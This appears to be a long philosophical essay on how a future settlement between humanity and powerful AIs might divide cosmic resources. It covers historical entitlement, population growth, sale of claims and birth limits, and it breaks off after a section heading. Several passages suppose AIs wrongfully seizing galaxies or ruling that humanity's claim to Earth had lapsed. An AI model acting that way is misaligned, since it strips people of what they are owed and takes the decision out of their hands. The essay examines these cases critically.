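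Attachment is another reason for humanity's share to include Earth. Waldron (2004), in *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, quotes David Hume's observation that we are most unwilling to part with things we have long used and enjoyed, but "can easily live without possessions" we never had. Waldron thinks such attachments can carry moral weight. Humans are attached to Earth's coastlines and forests, but hardly at all to a galaxy they have never seen.

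But Waldron does not think old entitlements last forever. His 1992 article "Superseding Historic Injustice" argues that a change in circumstances can make a holding unjust even if the owners came by it fairly. In his example, several groups live on a plain, each with its own waterhole. While there is enough water for everyone, group G may tell group F to use its own. Then all the waterholes in the east dry up except G's. G is no longer entitled to keep F out, and may have to ration the water among everyone nearby.

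In a second version, F unjustly invades out of greed before the drought and forces G to share its waterhole. Once the other waterholes dry up, F has a right to drink there, and its continued use stops being unjust. Waldron calls this the supersession of the injustice, and applies the idea to New Zealand. British settlers wrongfully acquired Maori land there in the nineteenth century, but the population is now about twenty times what it was in 1840, and most people of settler descent have nowhere else to go.

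If Waldron is right, being here first would not always entitle humans to keep their whole share. If digital minds had no other source of power, humans would have to share theirs. If AIs wrongfully took a galaxy from humanity and filled it with minds that could live nowhere else, justice might eventually require letting those minds stay.

These conclusions hold only in special circumstances. Waldron insists that the passage of time alone changes nothing, and that newcomers must have no practicable alternative. Even then, G has to share only until F can reasonably move elsewhere. AIs that had other stars available could not use this argument to justify taking Earth.

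In *Historical Rights and Fair Shares* (2012, first published in 1995), Simmons gives a limited defence of historical property rights, accepting that they can shrink when circumstances change but denying that they simply disappear. Simmons discusses David Lyons's example of castaways who have already divided up an island when others arrive. Lyons thinks the original castaways might have to give up private property altogether, but Simmons thinks they would usually only have to reduce their holdings.

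Suppose that ten castaways have ten hectares each and ten more people wash ashore. Under equal division, each original castaway would give up five hectares but could keep the land around their hut. Similarly, humans who had to give up part of the solar system could still insist on keeping Earth.

This works only while the reduced shares are worth having. If 5,000 people lived on the island, each would get a plot of 200 square metres, too small to feed anyone. Simmons allows that some things may be impossible to own privately because fair shares would be too small to use. Sunlight seems to be one of these things, since a human's share would be only 20 watts. It might then be better for humans and digital minds to own the Sun in common and divide its power according to need.

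*Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* (Harrison 2021) moves Waldron's example to a small planet where three groups of explorers have crashed, each near enough resources for one group to flourish. Group B wrongfully takes some of A's resources. Generations later, B's own supply disappears, and what A has left can barely keep both groups alive. Harrison accepts that A may no longer be able to demand its resources back, but thinks A could still have a claim to reparation, which might include an apology as well as material repayment. Similarly, if AIs stole a galaxy and innocent minds came to depend on it, the AIs could still owe humanity reparation. Harrison holds that reparation must come from the wrongdoers, so the innocent minds would not owe it.

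Someone also has to decide which changes in circumstances are important enough to override an old right. Christie's *Supersession of Indigenous Understandings of Justice and Morals* quotes Waldron conceding that everything depends on this. Christie objects that talk of supersession can push aside Indigenous peoples' own ideas of justice. Humans would have the same complaint if AIs, who stood to gain, decided by their own standards that humanity's claim to Earth had lapsed.

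### Claimants that someone chose to create

No one chooses a drought or a shipwreck, but most digital minds would exist because someone decided to create them. Suppose Waldron's plain has no drought. F's waterhole is ample until its members have a hundred children each and then ask G to share. G can reasonably reply that the parents should have made sure they had enough water first.

This reply is compatible with the principle that a mind's origin does not affect its moral status. The children matter as much as anyone else, but that alone does not oblige G to provide for them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest requiring anyone who creates a mind to set aside enough for it to live adequately without further help. New minds would then get their shares from their creators, and humanity's share would stay the same.

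It is harder to say what should happen if the creators break this rule. Waldron considers a version of the waterhole case in which F's members are stranded when the drought comes because they invaded. Even if the invaders deserve nothing, their infant children have done nothing wrong, and many would die on the long walk to the next waterhole, so G has to share with them. The same reasoning would give digital minds a claim on humanity's energy if they would otherwise die, even if AIs had created them to get that energy.

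Critics of Waldron's view object that it rewards injustice. Waldron replies that an unjust act is still unjust when someone is considering it, and that others should stop or reverse it while they can, even if its results may later become acceptable. But once innocent people depend on those results, he argues, turning them away to deter future wrongdoers would be another injustice, which he compares to hanging an innocent man. This is a good answer if somebody can stop the original wrong, but humans probably could not stop AIs that control most of the cosmos.

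Unlike thirsty children, digital minds might also be able to stop running during a shortage and resume later with their memories intact. A long pause might still harm them, but presumably much less than death would. If so, a shortage of power would give them a weaker claim on humanity's reserve than the children have on G's water.

The creators of new minds would also usually be rich. An AI that owns billions of stars could easily support a mind it makes without using Earth's sunlight. Humanity's old entitlement would be in danger only if AIs had filled everything else and would not make room. Even then, taking the sunlight that reaches Earth would let them run only one more mind for every 2.2 billion already living on the rest of the Sun's output.

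## Should the share be a place, an amount or a percentage?

If people keep Earth because they have always lived there, their claim is to a place. A claim based on need looks more like a claim to an amount, such as 2,500 watts for each person. A fair share is most naturally a percentage. An agreement between humans and AIs could define humanity's share in any of these ways. The choice would matter most if the parties had misjudged the size of the universe or the course of technology.

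### A place

Only a share defined as a place can protect people's attachments to particular lands, because no amount of energy can replace those lands. Such a share is also easy to identify, since humans and AIs can agree on which planet is Earth even if they disagree about how many galaxies are within reach.

But much of what makes Earth habitable comes from outside it. Suppose AIs surround the Sun with solar collectors inside Earth's orbit. Because energy is conserved, the collectors eventually radiate what they use as heat. If they radiate it evenly in all directions, Earth gets about as many watts as before, but as infrared radiation. Crops and forests cannot live on infrared, so they would die even though the AIs had taken nothing from the planet and had not reduced its energy supply.

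Smaller interference could do harm too. If AIs blocked one percent of the sunlight and sent the waste heat elsewhere, Earth's average temperature would fall by about 0.7°C, even before ice and clouds reacted. (A planet's temperature varies with the fourth root of the light it absorbs.)

The English doctrine of "ancient lights" can give an owner a right to the daylight that a window has received for twenty years, and a neighbour may not then build a wall that leaves the room too dark. A reserve on Earth would need similar rights over sunlight, the planet's orbit and the space around it. Listing them all in advance would be hard, because AIs would understand far better than humans what someone can do to a planet from a distance.

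An agreement meant to last longer than Earth stays habitable would also have to let humans exchange the planet for somewhere else.

### An amount

An amount protects a standard of living wherever people live, but it needs a unit with a stable value, and money is a poor one. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) describes a scenario it recommends rather than predicts, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 and governments pay every citizen a dividend. Most goods become so cheap that dollars are a bad measure of what people can buy, so the scenario pegs the dividend to computing power. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the payment rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for deflation.

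A payment that grows 64-fold in two years behaves more like a percentage, because it gives people part of a growing output instead of holding their standard of living steady.

A fixed amount of energy can become more or less useful over time. Better machines let people do more with each joule, but people's needs can also rise. Adam Smith observed that a day-labourer in eighteenth-century Britain would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, though the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen. If ordinary life in the year 2500 depends on equipment that draws 50,000 watts, a guarantee of 2,500 watts will keep people alive but exclude them from ordinary life.

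If the share is a fixed amount of energy, it also needs a delivery date, because digital descendants could in principle do far more computation with the same energy once the universe is colder.

The agreement could avoid these problems by promising enough for everyone to live at least as well as a comfortable person does now. That promise would keep its meaning through almost any change in technology. But someone would have to judge whether people were living that well, and the AIs providing the resources would have a stake in that judgment.

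### A percentage

A percentage rises and falls with the total, so if the endowment turns out to be larger than everyone estimated, humans get their share of the surplus. With a fixed amount, the AIs would keep all of it. A percentage also gives humans their share of any gain from better technology without renegotiation.

An agreement on a percentage still has to specify what the percentage is of. AIs that owed humanity 0.01 percent of all stars could choose to hand over only the faintest red dwarfs, some of which give off less than a thousandth of the Sun's light. If they owed 0.01 percent of all starlight, they could provide it from the galaxies that take longest to reach. Even a percentage needs a rule about places, perhaps one star in every 10,000 in each galaxy. In the Milky Way alone, that would be about 25 million stars.

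Humans would also have trouble checking the total. If only AIs have sent probes to distant galaxies, humans may have to rely on the AIs' reports of what is there.

### If the endowment is a thousand times smaller

Suppose the parties expect an endowment of 10^20 Suns. After they sign, engineers discover that probes cannot travel faster than a tenth of the speed of light. By Ord's rule for slower travel, that leaves a thousandth of the expected endowment, or 10^17 Suns.

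| Reserve | Expected size | Actual size | Part of the actual endowment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A place: the solar system | 1 Sun | 1 Sun | 1 in 10^17 |
| An amount: 10^16 Suns | 10^16 Suns | 10^16 Suns | 10% |
| A percentage: 0.01% | 10^16 Suns | 10^13 Suns | 0.01% |

If there turn out to be far fewer resources than expected, humans who chose the solar system lose nothing, although they started with by far the least. Humans who chose a fixed amount also lose nothing, but only because the AIs absorb the entire shortfall, and the human share rises from a tiny fraction to a tenth of everything. A fixed amount can even become impossible to deliver. If the AIs had promised 10^18 Suns, which looked like one percent of the total, they would owe ten times what exists.

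With a percentage, both sides lose 99.9 percent of what they expected. The human share still comes to 1,250 Suns for each of the eight billion people now alive, so the loss matters only to people who want something without limit, such as an endless life.

Overestimating the endowment would matter much more if the parties had picked the smallest percentage that seemed to cover human needs. The sunlight that reaches Earth is about 4.5 parts in 10^30 of the expected endowment. If the agreement promised that fraction and the endowment turned out to be a thousand times smaller than expected, people would get a thousandth of Earth's sunlight, and the oceans would freeze. A percentage is safe only when it is generous, so an agreement that aims to give people just enough would do better to promise the thing they need.

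The endowment could also shrink because other civilisations already hold part of it. If they held 99.9 percent, the numbers would be the same, but a distant place would be a much worse choice, because humans who had accepted a particular galaxy might find that it belonged to someone else. A percentage would still entitle them to part of whatever was left.

An agreement could combine these definitions, for example by promising humans Earth and its sunlight, plus a fixed amount or a percentage of other resources, whichever is larger. Humans would gain if the total turned out to be large and be protected if it turned out to be small. The AIs would bear the risk of a small total instead, and might reasonably ask for a lower percentage in return.

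### Holding the share together or separately

A generous reserve for humanity can still leave most humans with little, if a few people own it.

International law leans towards holding space in common, though not very clearly. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* describes how the diplomats who wrote the main space treaties between 1966 and 1979 saw outer space as a neutral zone belonging to no one and everyone. The first to arrive may be able to keep stars that belong to no one, but would need the others' permission to take stars that belong to everyone.

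Salter (2026), in *How do we settle the final frontier?*, reports that on November 3, 2026 the White House declared the solar system open to use and permanent settlement by American citizens. Salter also suggests that private settlements may be easier than public ones to reconcile with existing law. *How to make the future better* gives two reasons for thinking that space governance could be important, one of which is the chance to grab unowned resources in the solar system.

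If humanity holds its reserve in common, no individual can sell it or gamble it away, but whoever manages it decides what everyone gets. Alaska puts part of its oil income into a state fund and has paid residents a dividend from it since 1982. Residents cannot sell their part of the fund, but they also could not stop the governor from cutting the dividend roughly in half in 2016.

Individual holdings free people from depending on officials, but they tend to become unequal. If two people start with the same wealth and reinvest everything, one earning 5 percent a year and the other 4 percent, the first will be about 120 times as rich after 500 years. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi lists the conditions under which this process would continue until a few successful investors owned galaxies. They include that machines replace all human labour, that humans remain the main owners of capital,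 and that governments respect private property at any scale without much redistribution.

If AIs controlled nearly everything, humans would not be the main owners of capital, but the same process could still happen within the human reserve. It need not start from today's fortunes. *On owning galaxies* points out that an AI that cared about humanity's interests would have no obvious reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it took charge. AIs setting aside a reserve could divide it equally among people, but they would still have to decide whether people could sell their parts.

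### Letting people sell

*AI 2040* addresses this question in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team left this material out of the main text because they worried that auctions for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington. In the epilogue, people receive claims to space resources and can trade them for assets on Earth. Some buy up other people's galaxies, and wealth from before advanced AI permanently shapes who owns the cosmos. The epilogue treats the resulting underclass, which is rich by the standards of 2026, as tolerable in an otherwise wonderful future.

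There is a good case for allowing these sales. Most people have no plans for a galaxy billions of light-years away, and would prefer a better house or more time with their families. A few people would value the galaxy highly, perhaps because they want to fill it with happy minds. If someone in the first group sells to someone in the second, both get more of what they want, and forbidding the trade means telling adults they don't understand their own interests.

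The online reply on permanent inequality, which stressed the value of extra years of life, proposes making the claims inalienable, so that owners could not sell them, borrow against them or lease them for a thousand years. It argues that the resources would not lie idle, because almost everyone could find a use for them, even if only mining them and sending the output home.

Because the universe is expanding, nothing sent to most of the reachable universe could ever return to Earth. The reachable universe now ends 16.5 billion light-years away, and a round trip covers the distance twice, so nothing can go further than 8.25 billion light-years and still return. A sphere with half the radius has an eighth of the volume, so settlers in the other seven-eighths of the reachable universe could never send anything back to Earth, not even a message. The owner of a claim there could use it only by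 leaving forever, or by caring what happened in a place she would never hear from. Selling the claim might be the only way for her to benefit from it.

A problem with giving each person a share she can sell is that she would probably sell it cheaply. Ord's count of 20 billion reachable galaxies is 2.5 for each person now alive. The world's private wealth is very roughly $500 trillion. If buyers were willing to spend one percent of that on all the galaxies, each person's share would sell for $625, and somebody with $500 billion could buy out 800 million people and own a tenth of the galaxies.

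That price is only a guess, and it would rise if most people refused to sell for so little. But early prices would depend on how much money buyers had on Earth, not on what a galaxy might eventually be worth. A later government could also declare such sales unfair and reverse them.

Russia tried a smaller version of this in 1992, when the government began giving nearly 150 million citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the economy. The reply on permanent inequality describes the epilogue's free market in galaxies as a repeat of this design.

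The comparison is a fair warning, but vouchers were only part of what happened in Russia. Some of the largest fortunes came from the "loans for shares" auctions of 1995, where well-connected banks got stakes in oil and metal companies directly from the state. Russians were also selling during an economic collapse, when prices rose more than twentyfold in 1992. People living on a dividend of $1.6 million a year would have less need to take the first offer. But they would be at a greater disadvantage in judging it if the buyers had better AI advisers or were AIs themselves.

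If people can sell to AIs, billions of sales that each seemed sensible could together leave humanity with no reserve. People who think the claim belongs to humanity as a continuing people would say that those now alive had sold something that was not entirely theirs. Restricting sales to human buyers would prevent this, but sellers would get lower offers.

Inalienable rights are fairly common on Earth. The reply cites bans on selling organs, American pension and Social Security rights that people cannot sign over to others, and trusts that stop beneficiaries from selling their future payments. These mostly protect something a person will need later. The reply argues that, for the same reason, people should not be able to sell the space resources that determine how long they live.

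That reasoning is convincing for nearby stars, whose energy could keep the owner alive. It is much weaker for galaxies from which nothing can ever reach home. A rule that fits both arguments would make a large nearby share inalienable and let people sell the rest.

The supplement on space governance suggests a milder restriction, a waiting period before anyone can sell, and concedes that even this is somewhat paternalistic. Congress tried something similar when it settled Alaska Native land claims in 1971. It created corporations that received about 44 million acres, and it barred Native shareholders from selling their stock for twenty years. Before the ban expired, many feared that outsiders would buy control of the land, and Congress changed the law so that the ban continues unless a corporation's shareholders vote to lift it.

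A waiting period gives people time to learn what they own, but it only postpones the problem if they still need protection when it ends. Buyers can also get around the wait by paying now for a promise to sell later, unless courts refuse to enforce such promises. Alaska's solution lets the group decide when its members may sell, which is stricter than a delay but looser than a permanent ban.

### Releasing the cosmos in stages

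Another way to avoid locking in an early mistake is to hand out only part of the endowment at first. One option in the supplement is to distribute 10 percent of the resources now, 10 percent in a century, 10 percent in a millennium, and so on.

At the present rate, cosmic expansion would put only one in five million reachable galaxies out of reach during a delay of 1,000 years. But if each wait were ten times longer than the one before, the ninth release would come after a billion years, when about a fifth of those galaxies would be out of reach. The later releases would therefore have to come sooner.

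The reply on permanent inequality suggests allocating by distance instead. People would divide everything within 1,000 light-years now, and allocate each further 1,000-light-year shell through a later competition or civic process. If stars are about as dense throughout the first sphere as they are near the Sun, it contains some 17 million of them, or one for every 480 people. That is a tiny part of the Milky Way, so nearly everything would remain unallocated. Allocating a new shell every thousand years would also match the fastest pace at which anyone could settle them.

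However, shells of equal thickness would be very unequal in value. The second has seven times the volume of the first, and the third has nineteen times. Beyond the edge of the Milky Way, more than two thousand consecutive rounds would offer little except a few small galaxies before the shells reached Andromeda. Releasing the same number of stars in each round would work better.

Both schemes let people correct a bad rule before the next round, which matters because nobody has divided a galaxy before. Forethought similarly suggests holding back probes until people have had time to reflect and technology has nearly matured, because laws for distant colonies might be impossible to change if they are sent out too early. Staging also weakens the motive to get rich by any means before advanced AI arrives, since people's wealth on that date would no longer fix their share forever. The epilogue's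 remedy, giving 10 percent of resources to people who behaved altruistically, seems less likely to help. According to the reply, people who fear being poor forever will tend to accumulate wealth instead of hoping for a prize, and some would learn to fake the altruism.

Unallocated stars need protection in the meantime. If anyone can take them, people have reason to race for them, and Forethought warns that the racers might burn a large part of the resources to make their probes faster.

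The winners of the first round could also use their wealth to write the rules for the next, so staging works best if the first division is fairly equal. If each round gave everyone alive at the time an equal claim, people could increase their share by copying themselves or having more children beforehand, unless the rules counted each lineage as one claimant.

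## Is humanity owed more if it has more children?

A population that doubles can demand twice as much if AIs have promised every human 2,500 watts, but not if they have promised humanity the solar system or 0.01 percent of the cosmic endowment. The wording of an agreement could therefore determine whether humanity gets more by having more children, perhaps without anyone intending it.

People could have three different entitlements. A right to replacement would let them have enough children to replace those who die. A right to grow within the reserve would let them have more children than that, but they would have to divide the same resources among more people. A right to a growing reserve would require AIs to hand over more resources whenever the human population grows.

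The idea that the claim belongs to a continuing people implies almost directly that it covers children who replace the dead. Population growth within a fixed reserve takes nothing from the AIs, so they would have little reason to object, though some humans might. A growing reserve is much harder to justify, because someone else has to give up resources for it. The interests of the extra children don't easily justify it either. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people", and on that view nobody wrongs a child by not conceiving it.

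Suppose the AIs set aside enough for 10 billion people, close to the peak that the United Nations projected in 2024 for later this century, at 2,500 watts each. The reserve is then 2.5 × 10^13 watts. If the population grows by 0.5 percent a year, it doubles after

ln 2 / ln 1.005 ≈ 139 years,

and each person's share halves.

| Years | People | Watts each, if the reserve is fixed | Reserve needed for 2,500 watts each |
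|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 billion | 2,500 | 2.5 × 10^13 |
| 139 | 20 billion | 1,250 | 5 × 10^13 |
| 278 | 40 billion | 625 | 1 × 10^14 |
| 645 | 250 billion | 100 | 6.3 × 10^14 |

After 645 years each person would have about as much power as a human body uses, with none left for growing food, so people would be starving well before then. Enlarging the reserve instead would take little from the AIs for a long time, since even the largest reserve in the table is less than two trillionths of the Sun's output. But a population growing 0.5 percent a year would need the Sun's entire output after about 6,100 years, and no finite share could support that growth forever.

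### Two societies that start out equal

The philosopher John Rawls argues against something like a growing reserve in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), his account of justice between societies. He imagines two free and decent societies with the same wealth, the same number of people and rather high population growth. Both give women the elements of equal justice. In one, women flourish in politics and business, and the population gradually stops growing. In the other, women freely hold religious and social values that keep the birth rate high. Some decades later, the first society is twice as wealthy as the second. Rawls thinks taxing the first to benefit the second would be unacceptable, since each made its own decisions.

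Rawls does accept a duty to assist what he calls burdened societies, which lack the traditions, skills or resources to govern themselves decently. The duty ends once a society can manage its own affairs, even if it is still fairly poor. Rawls also says that a country must take care not to have more people than its land and economy can sustain, but adds that failing to do so does not reduce the duty of assistance. So by his argument, the AIs would not owe a growing humanity wealth equal to their own, but they would have to help if people were starving.

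The argument also depends on the equal start. Humanity has to receive what it is owed before anyone can hold it responsible for how many people share it. In the AI scenario, one side might have 10^20 stars and the other might have one. If that division was unfair, the AIs cannot defend it by pointing to human birth rates, just as a landlord who seized most of a valley cannot blame his tenants for being crowded.

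Rawls also conjectured that almost every society has enough resources to govern itself well. He thought political culture mattered far more, and cited Japan, which had done well with few natural resources. That may be true of countries that can trade and invent, but it would no longer be true of a population living on 100 watts per person.

The university course outline *Brian Barry, Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice* summarises a paper in which Barry applies similar reasoning to generations. People are not responsible for the physical conditions they inherit, so each generation should leave the next one able to live as well as it did. But Barry holds later generations responsible for their own numbers. We owe them an equal opportunity on the assumption that their population will be no larger than ours, and if they let it grow, they must bear the consequences. For the AIs, this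 would mean maintaining a reserve for 10 billion people indefinitely and adding nothing to it if the population grew.

One doubt about this, raised in the outline, is that people also inherit the size of their population. Someone born in year 139 of the example did not choose to be one of 20 billion. Barry points out that so many people were then under fifteen that the population would double even with two children each. That growth comes from an age structure created by earlier decisions. A fair agreement would therefore base the reserve on the peak that the existing population is already heading for, and apply Barry's rule only to growth beyond it.

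### Who should pay for a new claimant

Barry and Rawls hold whole generations or societies responsible for population growth, while other philosophers hold parents responsible. Olsaretti points out in *Children as negative externalities?* that egalitarians usually assume, without defending it, that parents and non-parents should share the costs of children. But she writes in *Featured Philosop-her* (2015) that most of the few political philosophers who have written about the question want parents to bear many or most of those costs.

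The strict version of this view is called Parental Provision, a term from Paula Casal and Andrew Williams, who defend a form of it. Eric Rakowski does too. In *Equal Justice* (1991), he pointed out that particular people are responsible for a child's existence, and he thought it unjust for them to make everyone else accept a smaller share.

Olsaretti, in *Egalitarian Justice, Population Size and Parents' Responsibility for the Costs of Children*, imagines two people with 30 units of resources each, one of whom has a child. If all three share equally, each gets 20, and each share falls to 15 when a grandchild is born. Under Parental Provision the person without children keeps 30 throughout. The parent passes all 30 units to the child, who passes them on to the grandchild.

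Hillel Steiner and Peter Vallentyne defend this result by comparing having a child to using up resources. Someone who used up 20 of his 30 units could not then demand an equal part of the 40 that remained, and they think that having a child gives him no better reason to demand a new division. They hold that people have a right to an equal initial share, not to one that stays equal. In *Equality and the Duties of Procreators*, Vallentyne (2002) states the duty more narrowly, saying that parents must ensure that their offspring neither violate other people's rights nor worsen those people's position under the rules of equality.

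An obvious reply is that the children are no more to blame than the stranded infants in Waldron's waterhole case. Olsaretti notes that defenders of Parental Provision can accept this and say that everyone must help provide for children whose parents cannot. But they would have to regard this as an injustice to non-parents, tolerable only because abandoning the children would be worse.

If human children were starving, AIs with billions of stars should certainly feed them. It would be grotesque to refuse in order to save two trillionths of one star. But an unconditional promise of rescue would amount to a reserve that grows with the population, except that people would have a lower standard of living. In return for rescue, the AIs could reasonably ask that births fall to replacement level, so that the same emergency did not recur with twice as many people.

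Less drastic limits on sharing are also possible. In *Children as public goods at what cost*, which mentions Britain's two-child limit, Shields argues that deciding who should share the costs of children leaves open how much they should pay. Under the limit, most families got no extra money from two means-tested benefits, Universal Credit and Child Tax Credit, for a third or later child born from April 2017, though they still received Child Benefit. Parents had to meet most of the cost of another child themselves, which is close to the position of a population growing within a fixed reserve. Critics objected that the limit made children poor because of their parents' choices, and in 2025 the government decided to abolish it.

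The other main reply is that children benefit people besides their parents. Olsaretti argues that what people usually divide is mostly the product of social cooperation, which continues only because somebody raises the next generation of workers and citizens. A childless person who claims a fair share of that product claims some of the benefits of other people's children. She cannot then complain that the children have costs, or that fewer of them would have benefited her more. Rakowski, Casal and Williams all reject arguments of this kind.

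The reply gives little support for a reserve that grows with the population, whoever is right about pensions and schools. Olsaretti concedes that Parental Provision looks strong for dividing things that would exist even if nobody had children. Stars would exist either way. And if advanced AIs have no use for human labour, another billion humans would not add to what the AIs have. The AIs may owe something for the knowledge that earlier generations passed on to them, but that debt does not increase when more people are born.

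Olsaretti's objections are much more persuasive when applied within humanity. If only parents had duties to future people, those without children could burn the reserve's hydrogen for their own amusement, leaving none for other people's descendants. It makes more sense for humans to share the costs of children among themselves, without passing them on to the AIs. These two positions are compatible, since Olsaretti treats Rawls's argument about whole peoples as separate from Parental Provision and says her criticisms of one do not straightforwardly apply to the other.

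*Luck Egalitarianism and Procreation* (Thoma, 2012) adds the qualification that it seems unacceptable to make parents whom an unequal society has already disadvantaged pay the full cost of what justice requires for their children. Humans with an unfairly small reserve could raise the same objection with the AIs.

### The test of a baby every few minutes

In rich countries people may have as many children as they like, and the state supports children whose parents fail to support them. Bostrom and colleagues argue that this system could not continue once digital minds exist, because anyone could then create an unlimited number of dependants. But a rule that restricts copying by digital minds and not reproduction by humans looks like discrimination.

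Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a biochemical reactor. Some people would have babies they couldn't support, and any welfare system would soon be bankrupt. Human societies would presumably restrict the practice. If so, similar restrictions may be acceptable for digital minds that can multiply as quickly.

This is a good argument, but it justifies restricting an ability, whoever has it. Humans would be exempt only because they reproduce slowly. A population that doubles every year grows a thousandfold in ten years, and one that grows by 0.5 percent a year takes almost 1,400. That difference is decisive for next year's welfare budget but matters much less in a settlement meant to last billions of years.

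Because human populations grow slowly, humans could agree on limits that took effect only if their numbers began to strain the reserve, whereas digital minds would need limits in advance. Today's low birth rates in most of the world don't guarantee that this will never happen. Bostrom and colleagues expect evolution to favour people whose dispositions lead them to have large families under modern conditions. North America has roughly 400,000 Amish, and their numbers have been doubling about every twenty years. At that rate, there would be 10 billion of them in less than 300 years. That growth probably won't continue, but a small group that keeps growing eventually determines the growth rate of the whole population.

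### Slow births and very long lives

Longer lives could also fill humanity's reserve. Suppose 10 billion people each live for 80 years and every couple has two children. Each year, 125 million people are born and as many die. If medicine extends life to 1,000 years and families stay the same size, births continue at the same rate but deaths nearly stop for nine centuries. The population levels off at 125 billion, and a fixed reserve that once gave each person 2,500 watts now gives each person 200.

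If nobody ever died, two children per couple over their whole lives would still add only 125 million people a year. The population would grow steadily rather than exponentially, and after a billion years it would need less than a millionth of the Sun's output at 2,500 watts per person. If couples instead had two children every century, the population would double each century and need the Sun's entire output within a few thousand years. So for people with very long lives, a low annual birth rate is not enough, and a limit has to apply to the number of children in a lifetime.

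Someone who lives for 1,000 years uses as many resources as a dozen people who live for 80 years one after another. Olsaretti says that a complete account of justice and population size would have to cover longevity as well as births. Equal treatment is another reason to consider longevity. If the AIs limited copying but let humans live forever at public expense, they would be restricting growth in digital minds' resource use while subsidising it for humans.

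The comparison may even favour some digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to lead to the frequent deletion of obsolete minds, which could have lived for a very long time. Dying young when others live long might give these minds an especially strong claim to more time. A digital mind's claim to a second year of life could well be stronger than a human's claim to her ten-thousandth.

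### Bonds, quotas and free additions

The rules these writers suggest for new digital minds work quite differently when humans have to follow them. One rule would require creators to set aside a bond, an endowment for each new mind to live on.

The energy part of the bond could be tiny for a human. An 80-year life at 2,500 watts takes 6.3 × 10^12 joules, the energy released by fusing ten grams of hydrogen into helium. That amount would be negligible to people who owned the Sun's matter and could fuse it. But no finite bond could cover an endless life, so the rule would have to specify how many years the parents must provide for.

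A bond is much harder to provide when the reserve is a fixed flow of power that people already use in full. A couple with 2,500 watts each would have to give everything to two children, as in Olsaretti's example, leaving themselves nothing to live on. Yet this couple is only replacing itself. In a stable population, newborns take over the shares of people who have just died, most of them strangers. A right to replacement therefore means that the shares of the dead return to a common pool for newborns, and parents should need a bond only for children beyond replacement.

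Bonds also make parenthood depend on wealth. John Stuart Mill thought a state could legitimately forbid couples to marry unless they could show they had the means to support a family. Several German states had such laws in the nineteenth century, and one result was many births outside marriage.

Quotas avoid this by giving everyone the same allowance. For 10 billion people living 80 years, the quota would be 125 million births a year. The economist Kenneth Boulding proposed in 1964 that every young woman receive certificates for about 2.2 children, which she could sell in fractions. People who wanted no children could pass their allowance to people who wanted four without changing the total. Letting people sell freely would bring back part of the problem with bonds, since the poor would be more likely to sell.

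Bostrom and colleagues also suggest allowing occasional additions to the population without a bond, as long as the population grows no faster than the economy. The philosopher Bruce Ackerman similarly imagined a spaceship with a million people and a million grains of manna, an all-purpose resource. In his view, the passengers may have two million children if they invest enough to have two million grains when the children come of age.

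Humans on a fixed reserve cannot get more sunlight, but they can learn to use it more efficiently. If they got 0.5 percent more out of each watt every year, the population in the worked example could grow at the same rate without anyone becoming poorer. Nobody would become richer either, because the new people would use up the entire gain. Once efficiency stopped improving, further population growth would make people poorer.

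The rule's effect depends largely on which economy it refers to. If it means the whole economy, including the AIs', human growth of 0.5 percent would easily satisfy the rule as long as the AIs were growing faster, and the AIs would help support the newcomers. Humanity's reserve would then grow, but only temporarily. Digital minds would be entitled to grow at the same rate. If the rule instead gave free places to whoever claimed them first, digital minds would take them all before most human couples had decided whether to have a child.

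### Would a cap violate reproductive liberty?

Philosophers disagree about whether there are any procreative rights (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Parenthood and Procreation*). People who defend such rights can mean different things by them. *The Right to Procreate* (Shanner 1995) argues that a right to have children differs from rights over contraception, abortion and the management of pregnancy. Those rights mainly protect a person's control of her own body. They forbid forced sterilisation under any population policy, but they do not oblige anyone to provide for a fifth child.

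Olsaretti assumes that people have a right to choose whether to have children, and that coercion interferes with it, as do measures meant to make having children prohibitively expensive or difficult. By that standard, a government that requires a bond covering only what a child will need does not interfere, but one that doubles the bond to keep births down does. Olsaretti also assumes that the right has limits, including duties to the future child and other people's equal right to have children. If some families filled the reserve, others would be unable to have any children.

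The freedom to have children does not include a right to a larger reserve. If the original reserve was fair, AIs could refuse to enlarge it without stopping anyone from having children. They would not need to regulate births either, since they could fix the size of the reserve and let humans decide how to live within it.

A legal cap at replacement level restricts people's liberty to have children, and whether it is justified depends on how close the reserve is to full and how the cap works. Barry counts raising a family as a vital interest, but thinks even a one-child rule would not be unjust between contemporaries if it applied to everyone. A limit of two children per couple leaves much more room for that interest. Some people would still lose something important to them, especially if their religion encourages large families. A limit on total births with transferable allowances would be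 easier on them than a limit on each couple, because the many people who want one child or none could transfer their unused allowances.

Humans may not need a cap on their population for a long time. Rawls contrasts China, which imposed harsh limits on family size, with the Indian state of Kerala, which expanded women's education, property rights and political participation. Between 1979 and 1991, the birth rate fell from 2.8 to 2.0 in China, while in Kerala it fell from 3.0 to 1.8 without state coercion. As long as measures like Kerala's keep numbers roughly level, a compulsory limit would restrict people for no good reason.

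If people stopped ageing, "replacement level" could mean two different caps. The first would match births to deaths and keep the population constant, but if hardly anyone died, very few people could become parents, which would take away most of what reproductive liberty protects. The second would let each couple have two children over their lifetimes, which would preserve that liberty. A reserve with the Sun's whole output could support both the children and their unageing parents for as long as the Sun shines. Earth alone could not, because after 10,000 years it would have about 1.26 trillion people, with 120 square metres of land each, counting Antarctica.

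## Is a reserve of fixed size enough, or is humanity owed room to develop?

A couple with only two children may still want them to live for ten thousand years, think far more clearly than anyone does now, or settle around another star. An agreement between humans and AIs therefore has to cover how far people may develop as well as how many there may be.

In a comfortable reserve on Earth, ten billion people could each live in good health for about a century, spending their time much as contented people do today. Their descendants could live the same way for the next billion years. Nobody would be miserable, but by some definitions this would still be a catastrophe, because humanity would not be free to extend its lifespans, abilities and territory.

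### Stagnation and lost potential

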